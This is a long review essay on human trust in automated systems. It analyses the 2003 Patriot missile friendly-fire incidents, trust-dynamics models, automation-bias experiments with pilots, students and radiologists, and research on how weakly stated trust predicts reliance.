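John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years and led an Army study of its operators after the war. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) begins with the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where there is more traffic and objects are harder to identify.

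When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for people to control every step. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war overconfident and then reduced its crews' experience and training. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

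On March 22, 2003, a Patriot crew in Iraq shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. A military news report, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributes the error to a fault in the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. Investigators concluded that the crew had followed the rules.

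As a safeguard, commanders then had batteries stay in automatic mode but keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This was apparently meant to give people a second look at each target.

Eleven days later, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's conclusions about the next few seconds. The command centre also designated the track as a missile. A second battery, closer to the front, then detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

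The tactical director at the command centre then ordered the launchers to be made ready. Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired, destroying one of the jets and killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Accounts of the director's intention differ. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation's summary, which says the command centre's staff "had to quickly launch" a missile to intercept the Iraqi one. This implies they meant to fire. The accounts also differ on what the crews saw. Central Command concluded that the crews mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference created a false track where there was no missile, and that the Patriot missile found the jet with its own sensor while searching for a target.

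These differences affect what the case shows about trust. If Central Command is right, the crews made an error of commission by acting on a wrong label. If Hawley is right, they trusted a false track, but the launch resulted from a misunderstanding about what an order would do. A more sceptical director might have checked the track first, but he could still have misunderstood the order's effect. A clear display of the firing mode might have helped him more than a warning about overtrust. Better training in telling aircraft from missiles, which Konaev and colleagues emphasise, would also have been less useful if the track came from neither.

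The second battery's report may have been weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each radar shows a false missile once in 1,000 checks. If the errors are independent, both radars will show one in the same check only once in a million. But if the same interference affects both, two false reports are almost as likely as one. The available accounts don't establish whether the two batteries had shared interference, but crews who treat related reports as independent will become too confident.

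### Sorting the causes

The causes of the shootdown fit the three layers of trust only roughly, and several of the most important belong to the organisation.

| Type of cause | What may have contributed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | The operators were young and junior | Weak, because no one measured their tendency to trust |
| Situational | Little time, fear of chemical attack, matching reports | Good for the matching reports, indirect for the effects of fear |
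| Learned | Training to trust the software, little practice with unusual cases | Good, because official and specialist accounts broadly agree |
| Organisational | Use of automatic mode, the standby rule, short training, poor links between units | Good evidence that these conditions existed, less on how much each mattered |

The categories overlap. Trust that operators acquire in training is learned trust, but the organisation that designs the training also shapes that trust. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that the Patriot missile system's operating rules were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot faced nine enemy ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

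These numbers show how the situation can change how much people should trust a machine, even if the machine stays the same. Suppose Patriot recognises every enemy missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 20,500 for a missile. In a war with nine missiles and 41,000 flights, it will raise nine correct alarms and two false ones, so 18% of its alarms will be false. In a war with 900 missiles and 4,100 flights, the same error rate would probably produce no false alarms. A crew that rightly trusted almost every alarm in the second war would trust alarms too much in the first.

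The 18% matches the share of Patriot engagements that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory attributed to friendly fire. But the example's error rate is only illustrative, because one flight could pass several batteries and each could observe it many times.

### What one accident can show

A single accident can show how a safeguard can fail. The standby rule was supposed to give people more control, but under it, in automatic mode, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire, which no survey of attitudes would have revealed.

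Investigators can't tell from one accident how much each cause contributed, because they have no otherwise identical case in which that cause was absent. About 40 US Patriot units served in the war, presumably with similar training and the same Army culture, and most of them did not shoot down a friendly aircraft. Culture may help explain why such an accident was likely to happen somewhere, but explaining why it happened where and when it did requires more specific causes, such as the matching reports and the director's order.

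The decision to fire also does not prove that anyone trusted the machine very much. Suppose an incoming missile would kill 50 soldiers, firing would certainly stop it, and firing at a friendly jet would kill one pilot. A commander who wanted to minimise expected deaths would fire if the probability of a real missile were above about 2% (1/51). He could therefore fire even if he thought the alarm was probably false. Investigators who see only the launch may mistake a reaction to high stakes for excessive trust.

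In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the Tornado shootdown, McCarthy (2013) criticises investigations that use hindsight to trace events back to an operator's mistake and stop there. McCarthy uses a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson to examine why each decision made sense at the time and how the parts of the system affected each other. An accident can happen even if every part works as designed. In the shootdown, the standby rule and the automatic mode each worked as intended but were dangerous in combination.

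Hawley can partly answer the charge of hindsight, because he warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He recalls that a senior member of the investigating team read it after the war and said it had "predicted everything that happened". An earlier warning is stronger evidence than an explanation invented afterwards, although this account comes from Hawley himself, and many warnings about new weapons presumably never come true. He also reports that similar errors still occurred in later tests of Patriot when events departed from the script, and repeated failures under known conditions are more informative than a single accident.

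### Command culture, rules and oversight

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units did not fire again during the war, so reliance on the automatic mode ended regardless of what the operators thought of it. Konaev and colleagues similarly argue that a soldier may be willing to forgive a system that malfunctions, but the military's safety procedures determine whether she can use it again.

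Such rules can also be too strict. The Air Force's permission would often have arrived too late to stop a ballistic missile, so Hawley thinks the restriction effectively removed Patriot from the war. By then the Iraqis had no more missiles for it to stop. Against an enemy with more missiles, a rule that prevented friendly fire could have led to many deaths on the ground.

Superiors also influence trust through what they reward and punish. Hawley says that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. If an army punishes operators for firing wrongly but not for failing to fire, they may hesitate even when the machine is right. Punishing only failures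 to fire could make them follow every alarm.

People may also claim more trust than they feel. Lushenko notes that military leaders set norms their subordinates follow, and that people sometimes base their trust on how others treat a machine. A lieutenant whose colonel praises a new system has reason to praise it too. A survey would record her praise as trust, even if she privately double-checks everything the system does.

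The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control. Hawley agrees that people should be able to question the system but doubts that adding a human supervisor is enough. People are bad at watching for rare events, and a crew that can't judge what the system is doing adds little protection. A general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An average describes the workload in such a job poorly, so the single workload score in Pearson and colleagues' experiment is a poor guide to it.

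After the war, the Army added scenarios like the shootdowns to its training and taught operators how to check the system's classifications. But according to Hawley, it did not make the training much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. He contrasts Patriot units with air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. These are often described as high-reliability organisations, which stay alert to small errors that could become disasters. The comparison is plausible, but these organisations also differ from Patriot units in their tasks and how they select staff, so their safety records can't be used to isolate the effect of culture.

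Organisations, as well as operators, can misplace their trust. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, discuss the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner whose flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. They argue that Boeing trusted the software because earlier flight-control systems had been reliable, and that the US regulator trusted Boeing's certification. Calibrating the pilots' trust would not have corrected either mistake. Christianson and colleagues recommend introducing military AI in stages, teaching operators how people come to overtrust machines, and monitoring the operators as well as the AI. The proposals are sensible, but the paper supports them mainly with examples from aviation and driving rather than trials in military units.

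### Who depends on whom

The proposed factors include workload, risk, purpose, regulation, training and culture, and researchers could easily add more. Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study teamwork between people and machines, object that such lists explain little unless researchers also ask who depends on whom, and for what. High workload, for example, matters much more if an operator must check every target herself than if a colleague is free to do it.

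Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had earlier developed Coactive Design, a method that helps designers analyse these dependencies. Verhagen and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration*, describe a range from complete independence to required interdependence, in which the partners can do a task together but not alone. Defence against ballistic missiles is close to required interdependence, because people can't calculate an interception in time and Patriot's software can't reliably handle ambiguous targets. In automatic mode, however, the Army let the software act almost as if it needed no help.

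Applied to the shootdown, the analysis looks like this:

| Who | Depended on | For | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery crews | Radar and software | Recognising a missile | They received a wrong label or a false track |
| Command centre | Two batteries | Separate evidence of an attack | Both reports were wrong, perhaps for the same reason |
| Tactical director, in Hawley's account | Batteries and their software | Holding fire until he decided | Automatic mode turned his order into a launch |
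| Pilot | Crews, command centre and identification equipment | Recognising his jet as friendly | None of them did so in time |

The table includes the pilot, whom lists of factors affecting an operator's trust leave out. He never used the Patriot system, and his opinion of it made no difference, but he had more to lose from its mistakes than anyone who operated it. The analysis also suggests remedies much more specific than "reduce overtrust", such as showing the director which mode each battery is in or telling him whether two reports might share a source of error.

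The *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* framework extends the method to cover whether each partner is competent and willing to do its part, and whether outside conditions allow it. This brings the situation back into the analysis, but ties it to a particular point in the work. For example, time pressure on the tactical director mattered because he had to remember, within seconds, what his order would do.

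Experiments on single factors are still necessary despite Johnson and Bradshaw's objection. A map of dependencies shows where misplaced trust could do harm, but not how much an operator's trust will change when she is tired or frightened. The right map is also much easier to draw after an accident than before one. But the objection does expose a gap in the experiments, which is that participants didn't have to depend on the machines. Pearson and colleagues' students could ignore the map in their experiment and follow the officer, and Lushenko's officers only rated machines, whereas the Patriot crews had no other way to stop a missile.

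## The view that trust is learned from experience

The Patriot crews went to war with expectations from years of training. Researchers who think trust is learned from experience study how such expectations form and change. They describe trust as an estimate of what a machine will do, which a person revises after each success or failure.

If trust is learned from experience, a single rating doesn't show whether it is rising or falling. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in a machine at 70 out of 100. One started at 50 and has watched it work well for a month, while the other started at 90 and has seen three faults this week. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, complain that most earlier researchers took such "snapshots" of trust, usually with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment.

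### Faults in a simulated plant

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied these changes with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill bacteria. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments in which participants ran the plant by hand, left it to automatic controllers or combined the two. Participants rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee and Moray introduced faults of different sizes and tracked how trust and the choice of control changed over time.

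According to Lewis and colleagues, when faults continued from trial to trial, trust took six trials to reach its lowest point and then gradually recovered, even though the faults went on. Small faults had little effect, while large ones lowered trust and slowed its recovery.

The slow fall suggests that people adjust their previous level of trust rather than form a new opinion each time. Lee and Moray built this into a statistical model, in which trust after each trial depends on trust after the previous one, the plant's performance and any fault. Suppose an operator's trust is 8 out of 10 when a fault begins, and the fault would justify lowering it to 4. If she closes 30% of the remaining gap after each trial, her trust will be 6.8 after one trial, 6.0 after two and 4.5 after six.

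The recovery is harder to explain, because a person who only counted faults would trust the controllers less and less. Perhaps the operators learned to work around the faults. A cook whose oven runs 20 degrees too hot can set the dial lower, but can't do much about an oven whose temperature changes unpredictably. Lewis and colleagues report two other findings that fit this explanation. Faults of varying size lowered trust more than large constant ones, and people who knew about faults in advance did not necessarily lose trust. Operators seem to learn how a machine behaves and whether they can cope with it, as well as how often it fails.

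People also learn which parts of a plant to distrust. When one function failed, they came to distrust other functions that the same subsystem controlled, but not independent or similar subsystems. This inference is fairly sensible, and a single score for trust in the whole plant would not show this pattern.

Researchers disagree about where this learning starts. Some psychologists argue that trust in another person rests first on how predictable they are, then on how dependable, and finally on faith in how they will behave in future. Muir and Moray, in a 1996 study of a simulated pasteurisation plant, found the reverse order for trust in machines, starting with faith. But Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did. The claim that people begin with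 faith in a machine is therefore doubtful.

Lee and Moray concluded that operators decide whether to use automatic control by comparing their trust in it with their confidence in themselves. For example, an operator whose trust in automatic control is 7 out of 10 would use it if her self-confidence were 5, but would take over if her self-confidence were 9. Lewis and colleagues note that the same pattern did not appear in a later study with a higher level of automation.

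### A model that counts successes and failures

Guo and Yang turned the idea of a running estimate into a simple formula. They predict a person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

a / (a + b)

where a represents the person's good experiences with the machine and b the bad ones. Both start above zero, because people have expectations before they use a machine. Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. The two amounts can differ, since earlier studies had found that failures usually affect trust more than successes do.

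In the following illustration, a person starts with a = 3 and b = 1. A success adds 1 to a, and a failure adds 3 to b.

| Stage | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| After six successes | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| After one failure | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| After 27 further successes | 36 | 4 | 0.90 |
| After a second failure | 36 | 7 | 0.84 |

The first failure more than cancels the gain from six successes, and the person needs 27 more successes to regain the lost trust. The heavier weight on failures explains only part of this imbalance. If a failure added 1 to b instead of 3, the first failure would still lower trust from 0.90 to 0.82, whereas another success would have raised it only to 0.91. Recovery would then take nine successes. Someone who already expects success learns more from a failure than from another success. A finding that failures change trust more than successes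 do is therefore not necessarily evidence of prejudice against machines.

The formula also predicts where trust will settle. If a machine succeeds with probability r, and successes and failures add s and f, trust will approach

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

With weights of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time will settle at 0.75, and trust in one that is right 70% of the time at about 0.44. If these numbers were the person's estimates of each machine's success rate, she would permanently underestimate both. But they may reflect how much a failure harms her, in which case trust below the success rate is not necessarily a mistake.

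### How well the model predicts trust

Guo and Yang tested the formula on data from 39 people who had carried out a simulated surveillance mission with four drones. They steered the drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the images, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. The drones' automatic threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials.

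To predict one person's trust, the researchers estimated the starting values of a and b and the two weights. They began with values typical of the other 38 people and adjusted them to the person's own ratings in the first ten trials. After that, they gave the model a new rating only every tenth trial. The model's typical error was 0.072, or about 7 points on a scale of 100, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model, adapted to the same data, and 0.139 for a third model, OPTIMo.

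The comparison somewhat favours the new model. OPTIMo normally also uses people's behaviour, such as when they take over from a robot, but Guo and Yang left that information out so that all three models used the same data. They also did not test the simplest alternative, which is to assume that trust stays at the level the person last reported. Most participants' trust settled after the early trials, so this assumption might have done well. The new model was more accurate when ratings were more frequent, with an error of 0.059 when people reported their trust every second trial and 0.085 when they did so every 25th.

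The model predicts two groups poorly. Guo and Yang call them oscillators, whose trust fluctuated widely, and disbelievers, whose trust stayed low. Four people almost always reported very low trust. The researchers sorted people partly by how badly the model predicted them, so "oscillator" may describe a gap in the model rather than a type of person. Some oscillators may have reacted differently to missed threats and false alarms, which the model treats as the same kind of failure.

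It also assumes that the machine's ability never changes and that people see immediately whether it has succeeded. Both were true in the experiment, which lasted about an hour. Experience can be slower and less clear, as in Guo and Yang's example of a home robot. The robot reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment that the doctor has moved, because its calendar has not been updated. The person discovers the mistake only on arriving at the surgery.

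People also learn from what others tell them. *TIP* (2023), which models trust in teams of several people and robots, draws on reputation systems in online trade, where buyers can judge an unfamiliar seller by other buyers' experience. Second-hand experience can mislead if several people describe the same event. In the illustration, one failure lowers trust from 0.90 to 0.69. If three colleagues tell a new user about that failure and she thinks they mean three separate failures, her trust falls to 0.47.

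### Early errors and errors on easy tasks

In their review, Hoff and Bashir report that errors lower trust more when they occur early in a person's use of a system or on tasks the person finds easy.

Guo and Yang's formula partly explains the effect of early errors. In the table, the first failure lowers trust by 0.21 and the second, after many more successes, by only 0.06. But both take 27 successes to undo, and the order of events doesn't affect the final level of trust. Someone who sees one failure and then ten successes finishes with the same trust as someone who sees the ten successes first. The formula therefore can't represent a bad first impression that lasts.

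Lewis and colleagues mention some evidence that only recent experiences affect trust. If so, an early error should matter less and less to people who keep using the machine. But early errors could still do lasting damage if they make people stop using it, because those people will never see the successes that might change their minds. This suggests that employers should worry most about early errors when staff are free to abandon a system.

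An error on an easy task can be strong evidence that a machine is bad. Suppose a good detector misses 1% of obvious targets and 20% of hidden ones, while a poor detector misses 20% and 40%. A person thinks her detector is equally likely to be either one. If it misses an obvious target, the probability that it is the poor one rises to about 95% (0.20 / 0.21). If it misses a hidden target, the probability rises only to 67% (0.40 / 0.60). She would be right to lose more trust in it for missing an obvious target than for missing a hidden one.

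This reasoning fails if people and machines find different things difficult. A program might misread a sign that a child could read, yet detect faint shapes in the dark better than people do. A driver who judges the program by that mistake will trust it too little at night.

### How success leads to complacency

A long run of successes can make people stop checking a machine, which researchers call complacency. Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. This complicates the idea that trust is a running estimate of a machine's reliability, because people can learn only from the failures they notice.

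Suppose the person in the illustration starts again with a = 3 and b = 1 and uses a machine that makes ten mistakes in 100 tasks. If she checks every result, her trust will end at 0.75. If she checks one result in five and assumes that the rest are correct, she will find about two mistakes and her trust will end at 0.94, which may lead her to check even less.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured how much people stop checking their instruments when they have an automated aid. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while also watching some gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced when a gauge or the map required a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. On six of 100 events, the aid failed to announce a required response. Students with the aid missed an average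 of 2.4 of those events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. On six other events, the aid recommended the wrong action, and students followed it 3.9 times on average.

The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. They thought on average that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. People can therefore become complacent about a machine even when they think it is less reliable than it is. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors. The students had used the aid for little more than an hour, so people evidently don't need years of success with a machine before they stop checking it.

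Relying on the aid was reasonable overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They gained more on the events it handled correctly than they lost on the others. But if one missed event had caused a crash, the losses would have outweighed the gains.

Professional pilots make similar errors. *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reported the simulator study in which 25 pilots received a false fire alert. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) says that "virtually all" the pilots shut the engine down, whereas Konaev and colleagues say that every one did. The Aviation Today article adds that the experimenters had reminded the pilots before the flight of five other indicators of an engine fire. Pilots said afterwards that the alert alone did not justify a shutdown,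 so they apparently knew the rule but did not follow it.

When pilots described their decisions, they also tended to remember signs that had never appeared. Such false memories are a serious obstacle to correcting misplaced trust through experience, because a pilot who wrongly remembers that other instruments confirmed the fire will conclude that he was right to act.

Mosier and colleagues tried to reduce errors by making pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

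Expertise offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
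|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the later errors. It does help to separate experience reading mammograms from experience with the software. Years of reading mammograms give a radiologist her own standard for judging a suggestion, but she might have less reason to apply that standard after years with software that is nearly always right.

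Researchers have often blamed automation bias on having to do several tasks at once, as Skitka's students did. But in their review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) also found it in people with only one task, usually a diagnosis in which the machine's advice was hard to verify. They conclude that the bias seems to depend on mental effort rather than on multitasking alone, although few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* complicates this conclusion. Participants in that experiment missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on incorrect alerts, but neither more complex tasks nor interruptions made these errors more common.

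### Why training can lower or raise over-reliance

Training gives people experience with a machine before mistakes have real consequences, and its effect depends on what they learn from that experience. *Check the box!*, a 2023 paper on AI in hiring, cites studies in which people who had seen a system make errors during training checked it more often later. Trainees who see only successes have little reason to practise checking.

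Skitka's second experiment compared three kinds of instruction. It used the same flight tasks with 144 new students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group was told that they could verify the aid's recommendations, and another that they had to. The third group also had to verify them, and was also told that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what errors this causes and how to avoid them.

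| Instruction | Wrong recommendations followed (of six) |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, and here are the errors people make | 2.59 |

Students given an explanation of typical errors followed about a third fewer wrong recommendations than the first group. Ordering them to verify made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages or giving the pilot a partner. Even the best-instructed group followed more than two in five wrong recommendations.

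None of the instructions significantly reduced the number of events students missed when the aid was silent. A wrong recommendation gives people something to check at a particular moment, but to catch an event the aid misses, they have to keep watching all the instruments, which is the work the aid was supposed to save them. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* similarly concludes that attempts to reduce over-reliance, including those aimed at verification, have had little success.

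Training can also raise trust without giving people better grounds for it. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) cite an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which information people received before using a chatbot changed how trustworthy, empathetic and effective they found it. An instructor who describes a robot as a loyal companion might have the same effect. Webb and Hunt recommend instead that training explain how a robot makes decisions and where it may fail.

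Showing realistic errors is difficult when a machine is very reliable. Suppose it makes one error in 200 cases and a trainee sees 20 cases. She has about a 90% chance of seeing no errors (0.995²⁰), and she may conclude that the machine makes none. If the instructor adds three errors so that she can practise, she may conclude that it fails 15% of the time. Instructors who add errors can reduce this problem by telling trainees the real error rate, but people who have just seen three failures may find it hard to believe.

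### Apologies, explanations, promises and better performance

Engineers have looked for ways to restore trust after a machine fails. Webb and Hunt summarise this research, relying partly on a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert. No method has proved better than all the others.

| Method | Findings | What the person learns |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | More effective soon after the failure than later | That the machine has registered a failure |
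| Explanation | Mixed results, and less effective after a severe failure | Why it failed, if the explanation is accurate |
| Promise | Inconsistent effect of its own | What to expect next, if the machine keeps the promise |
| Better performance | Trust rises as people watch the robot succeed | How well it works now |

Promises are hard to assess because researchers often combine them with apologies or explanations. If a robot says "I'm sorry, my camera was dirty, and it won't happen again" and trust recovers, researchers can't tell which part helped. Denying the failure has also had mixed results.

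Of the ways to repair trust, better performance has the clearest logic because it gives people direct evidence. But it can be slow, and a rescue team in a burning building may not have time for it. In the illustration, it took 27 successes to make up for one failure. In Wright and colleagues' experiment, people who watched a simulated robot make mistakes also regained their trust slowly.

An explanation can justifiably speed up the recovery of trust if someone has fixed the fault. Suppose a robot dropped a box because a joint was loose, and a mechanic has since tightened it. The earlier failure is now a poor guide to what the robot will do next, so a person who knows about the repair should give it less weight. Guo and Yang's formula can't represent this because it counts every past failure in full, even if the machine has changed.

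An apology that restores trust in a machine is a problem if nobody has fixed the fault, because people become less careful while the machine remains just as likely to fail. Researchers who judge a repair method only by how far trust recovers would count such an apology as a success.

### Aiming for enough trust

Webb and Hunt argue that researchers have paid too much attention to repairing trust after obvious failures. Trust can also decline gradually, for example because a robot has moved too far away or its teammates no longer understand what it is doing. The amount of trust people need also changes with the task. They therefore propose that teams aim for sufficient trust, meaning enough for the task, rather than try to restore an earlier level.

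When a team has less trust than a task requires, it can raise trust through repair or better communication, or lower the amount the task requires by giving a person more control over the robot. Suppose trust has fallen to 0.69 after the first failure in the illustration. If mapping an empty building requires only 0.60, the robot can carry on without repair. If flying near civilians requires 0.85, the robot would need 14 more successes to reach that level, so a person should take over the controls for now.

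Webb and Hunt propose that teams agree, before a mission, on when control should change hands. During the mission, software would estimate trust from behavior, such as how often people override the robot, how closely they watch it and how they move around it, rather than interrupt them with questionnaires. The robot might explain itself or hand over control if trust were too low, or warn its teammates that a task was beyond its abilities if trust were too high. After the mission, the team would compare the estimates with what people actually did and consider whether other responses would have worked better.

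They also want people to keep control of morally difficult choices, such as whether a robot should continue watching a building or help a civilian leave it. They doubt that a robot could earn enough trust to make such decisions alone, however well it had performed before.

The proposal is a framework, and only parts of it have experimental support. Webb and colleagues tested coordinated movement as a possible sign of trust with 22 people, each of whom worked with two robots in an area of about 200 square metres. The researchers cut communication with the robots for part of the mission. Changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. One participant said of the lost communication, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Coordinated movement might therefore help software detect falling trust. But a person may also move out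 of step with a robot because she is busy or something is in her way, and software that treated this as distrust could apologise unnecessarily.

Trust can also be sufficient without being calibrated. A commander might need a soldier to trust a drone at 0.85 when the drone's record supports only 0.69. Raising the soldier's trust would let the mission proceed but make him overtrust the drone. Webb and Hunt's framework allows for this because it includes reducing trust and changing who is in control. The framework will improve decisions only if teams measure how well the machine performs as carefully as they measure how people feel about it.

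## Whether stated trust predicts what people do

Most findings on the causes of trust come from questionnaires, but the benefits and harms of working with a machine depend on what people do with it. A radiologist who accepts a false alert will call a healthy woman back for more tests, even if the radiologist reports little trust in the software. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) study over-reliance by examining incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defences, not people's opinions of those systems.

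*Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of experiments and surveys, found that studies often treated trust as an attitude or as a predictor of whether people would adopt a system. Fewer studies recorded whether people relied on a system less once its performance got worse. This gap matters mainly if stated trust doesn't closely predict reliance, because a designer could then raise trust scores without changing how anyone uses the machine.

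### How closely trust and reliance go together

Some experiments find a close link between stated trust and behaviour. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 42 people worked with an automated aid that recommended manoeuvres. The correlation between their trust in the aid and how often they followed its recommendations was 0.59 in one group and 0.67 in the other. But each group had only about 20 people, so the true correlation in the group with the 0.59 result could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

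The best pooled estimate is much lower, with an average correlation of 0.15 between people's trust ratings and how often they used an automated system or agreed with it. Trust therefore accounted for about 2% of the variation in use. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) calculated this average from published correlations, which ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from a sample of six people. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) also describes the average correlation as "quite low".

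The 0.15 estimate is imprecise. It combines 25 correlations, several of them from the same participants, and a single 2020 paper supplies about half the weight if correlations are weighted by sample size. Imperfect measurement also pulls correlations towards zero. Suppose the trust questionnaires have a reliability of 0.85 and the measures of use only 0.5, because a handful of decisions is a poor sample of someone's habits. The observed correlation would then be about 0.65 times the true one (√(0.85 × 0.5)), so a true correlation of 0.23 would appear as 0.15. Even with a correlation of 0.23, trust would explain only about 5% of the variation in use.

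A study of specialists had a similar result. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an online experiment with 224 dermatologists, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI system's advice. Dermatologists who trusted the system more were better at adopting right advice but worse at resisting wrong advice. The paper states that trust explained 24.1% and 21% of the variation in these two abilities, but the test statistics it reports imply only about 5.9% and 4.4%. The larger numbers are probably correlations (0.24 and 0.21), which must be squared to give the share of variation explained.

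*Adjust for Trust* (2025) seems to contradict these results. It reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between users' latest trust rating and how often they switched to an AI system's answer. But the researchers grouped the decisions by trust level and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the differences between individual decisions.

Suppose people make equal numbers of decisions at five levels of trust, and switch to the AI's answer in 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% of them. The correlation between trust and switching is 1 across the five averages but only 0.14 across the individual decisions, because people at every level of trust sometimes switch and sometimes don't. A company with a million users can therefore expect more of them to accept its software's advice if average trust rises, but a supervisor can't reliably predict from a trust score whether one employee will accept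 the next recommendation.

The grouped data support the dermatologists' results in one respect, since people accepted more wrong advice when their trust was high and rejected more right advice when it was low. Trust seems to make people more willing to follow advice in general, but no better at telling good advice from bad.

### Why the link is weak

One reason is that people also consider how well they could do the task themselves, as Lee and Moray found with their simulated plant. Patton tested this in three experiments, one on managing a warehouse and two on detecting hostile ships. People used the automation more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in themselves. Two people who trust a machine equally may therefore use it differently. In the last experiment, use also depended on how hard people felt they were working.

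Another reason is that people use rating scales differently. One operator may never give any machine more than 6 out of 10, while another gives 9 to any machine that works. Each might follow more advice when their own trust rises, yet comparing the two would show no link. So even when the correlation across people is low, changing someone's trust may still change their behaviour.

Experiments that vary a machine's reliability come closer to testing such changes. Patton and Wickens reviewed them and found that higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased use. A designer who sees trust ratings rise should therefore expect use to rise less.

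It is also uncertain whether trust leads to use or results from it. According to Patton, Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1989 that depending on automation can raise trust in it, because people want to trust what they depend on. If so, some people say they trust a machine because they already use it, and a campaign to raise trust among those who don't use it may do little to make them start.

Trust may predict how closely people watch a machine better than whether they follow it. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, predicts that drivers who trust the automation will keep it switched on and monitor the driving less. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, which would explain almost 10% of the variation. The average excludes an experiment in which people had to click to see more information, since clicking takes more effort than a glance. But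 the remaining correlations come from only 41 people in two studies, so more research is needed to establish whether trust predicts monitoring better than it predicts following the machine.

### Using AI without trusting it

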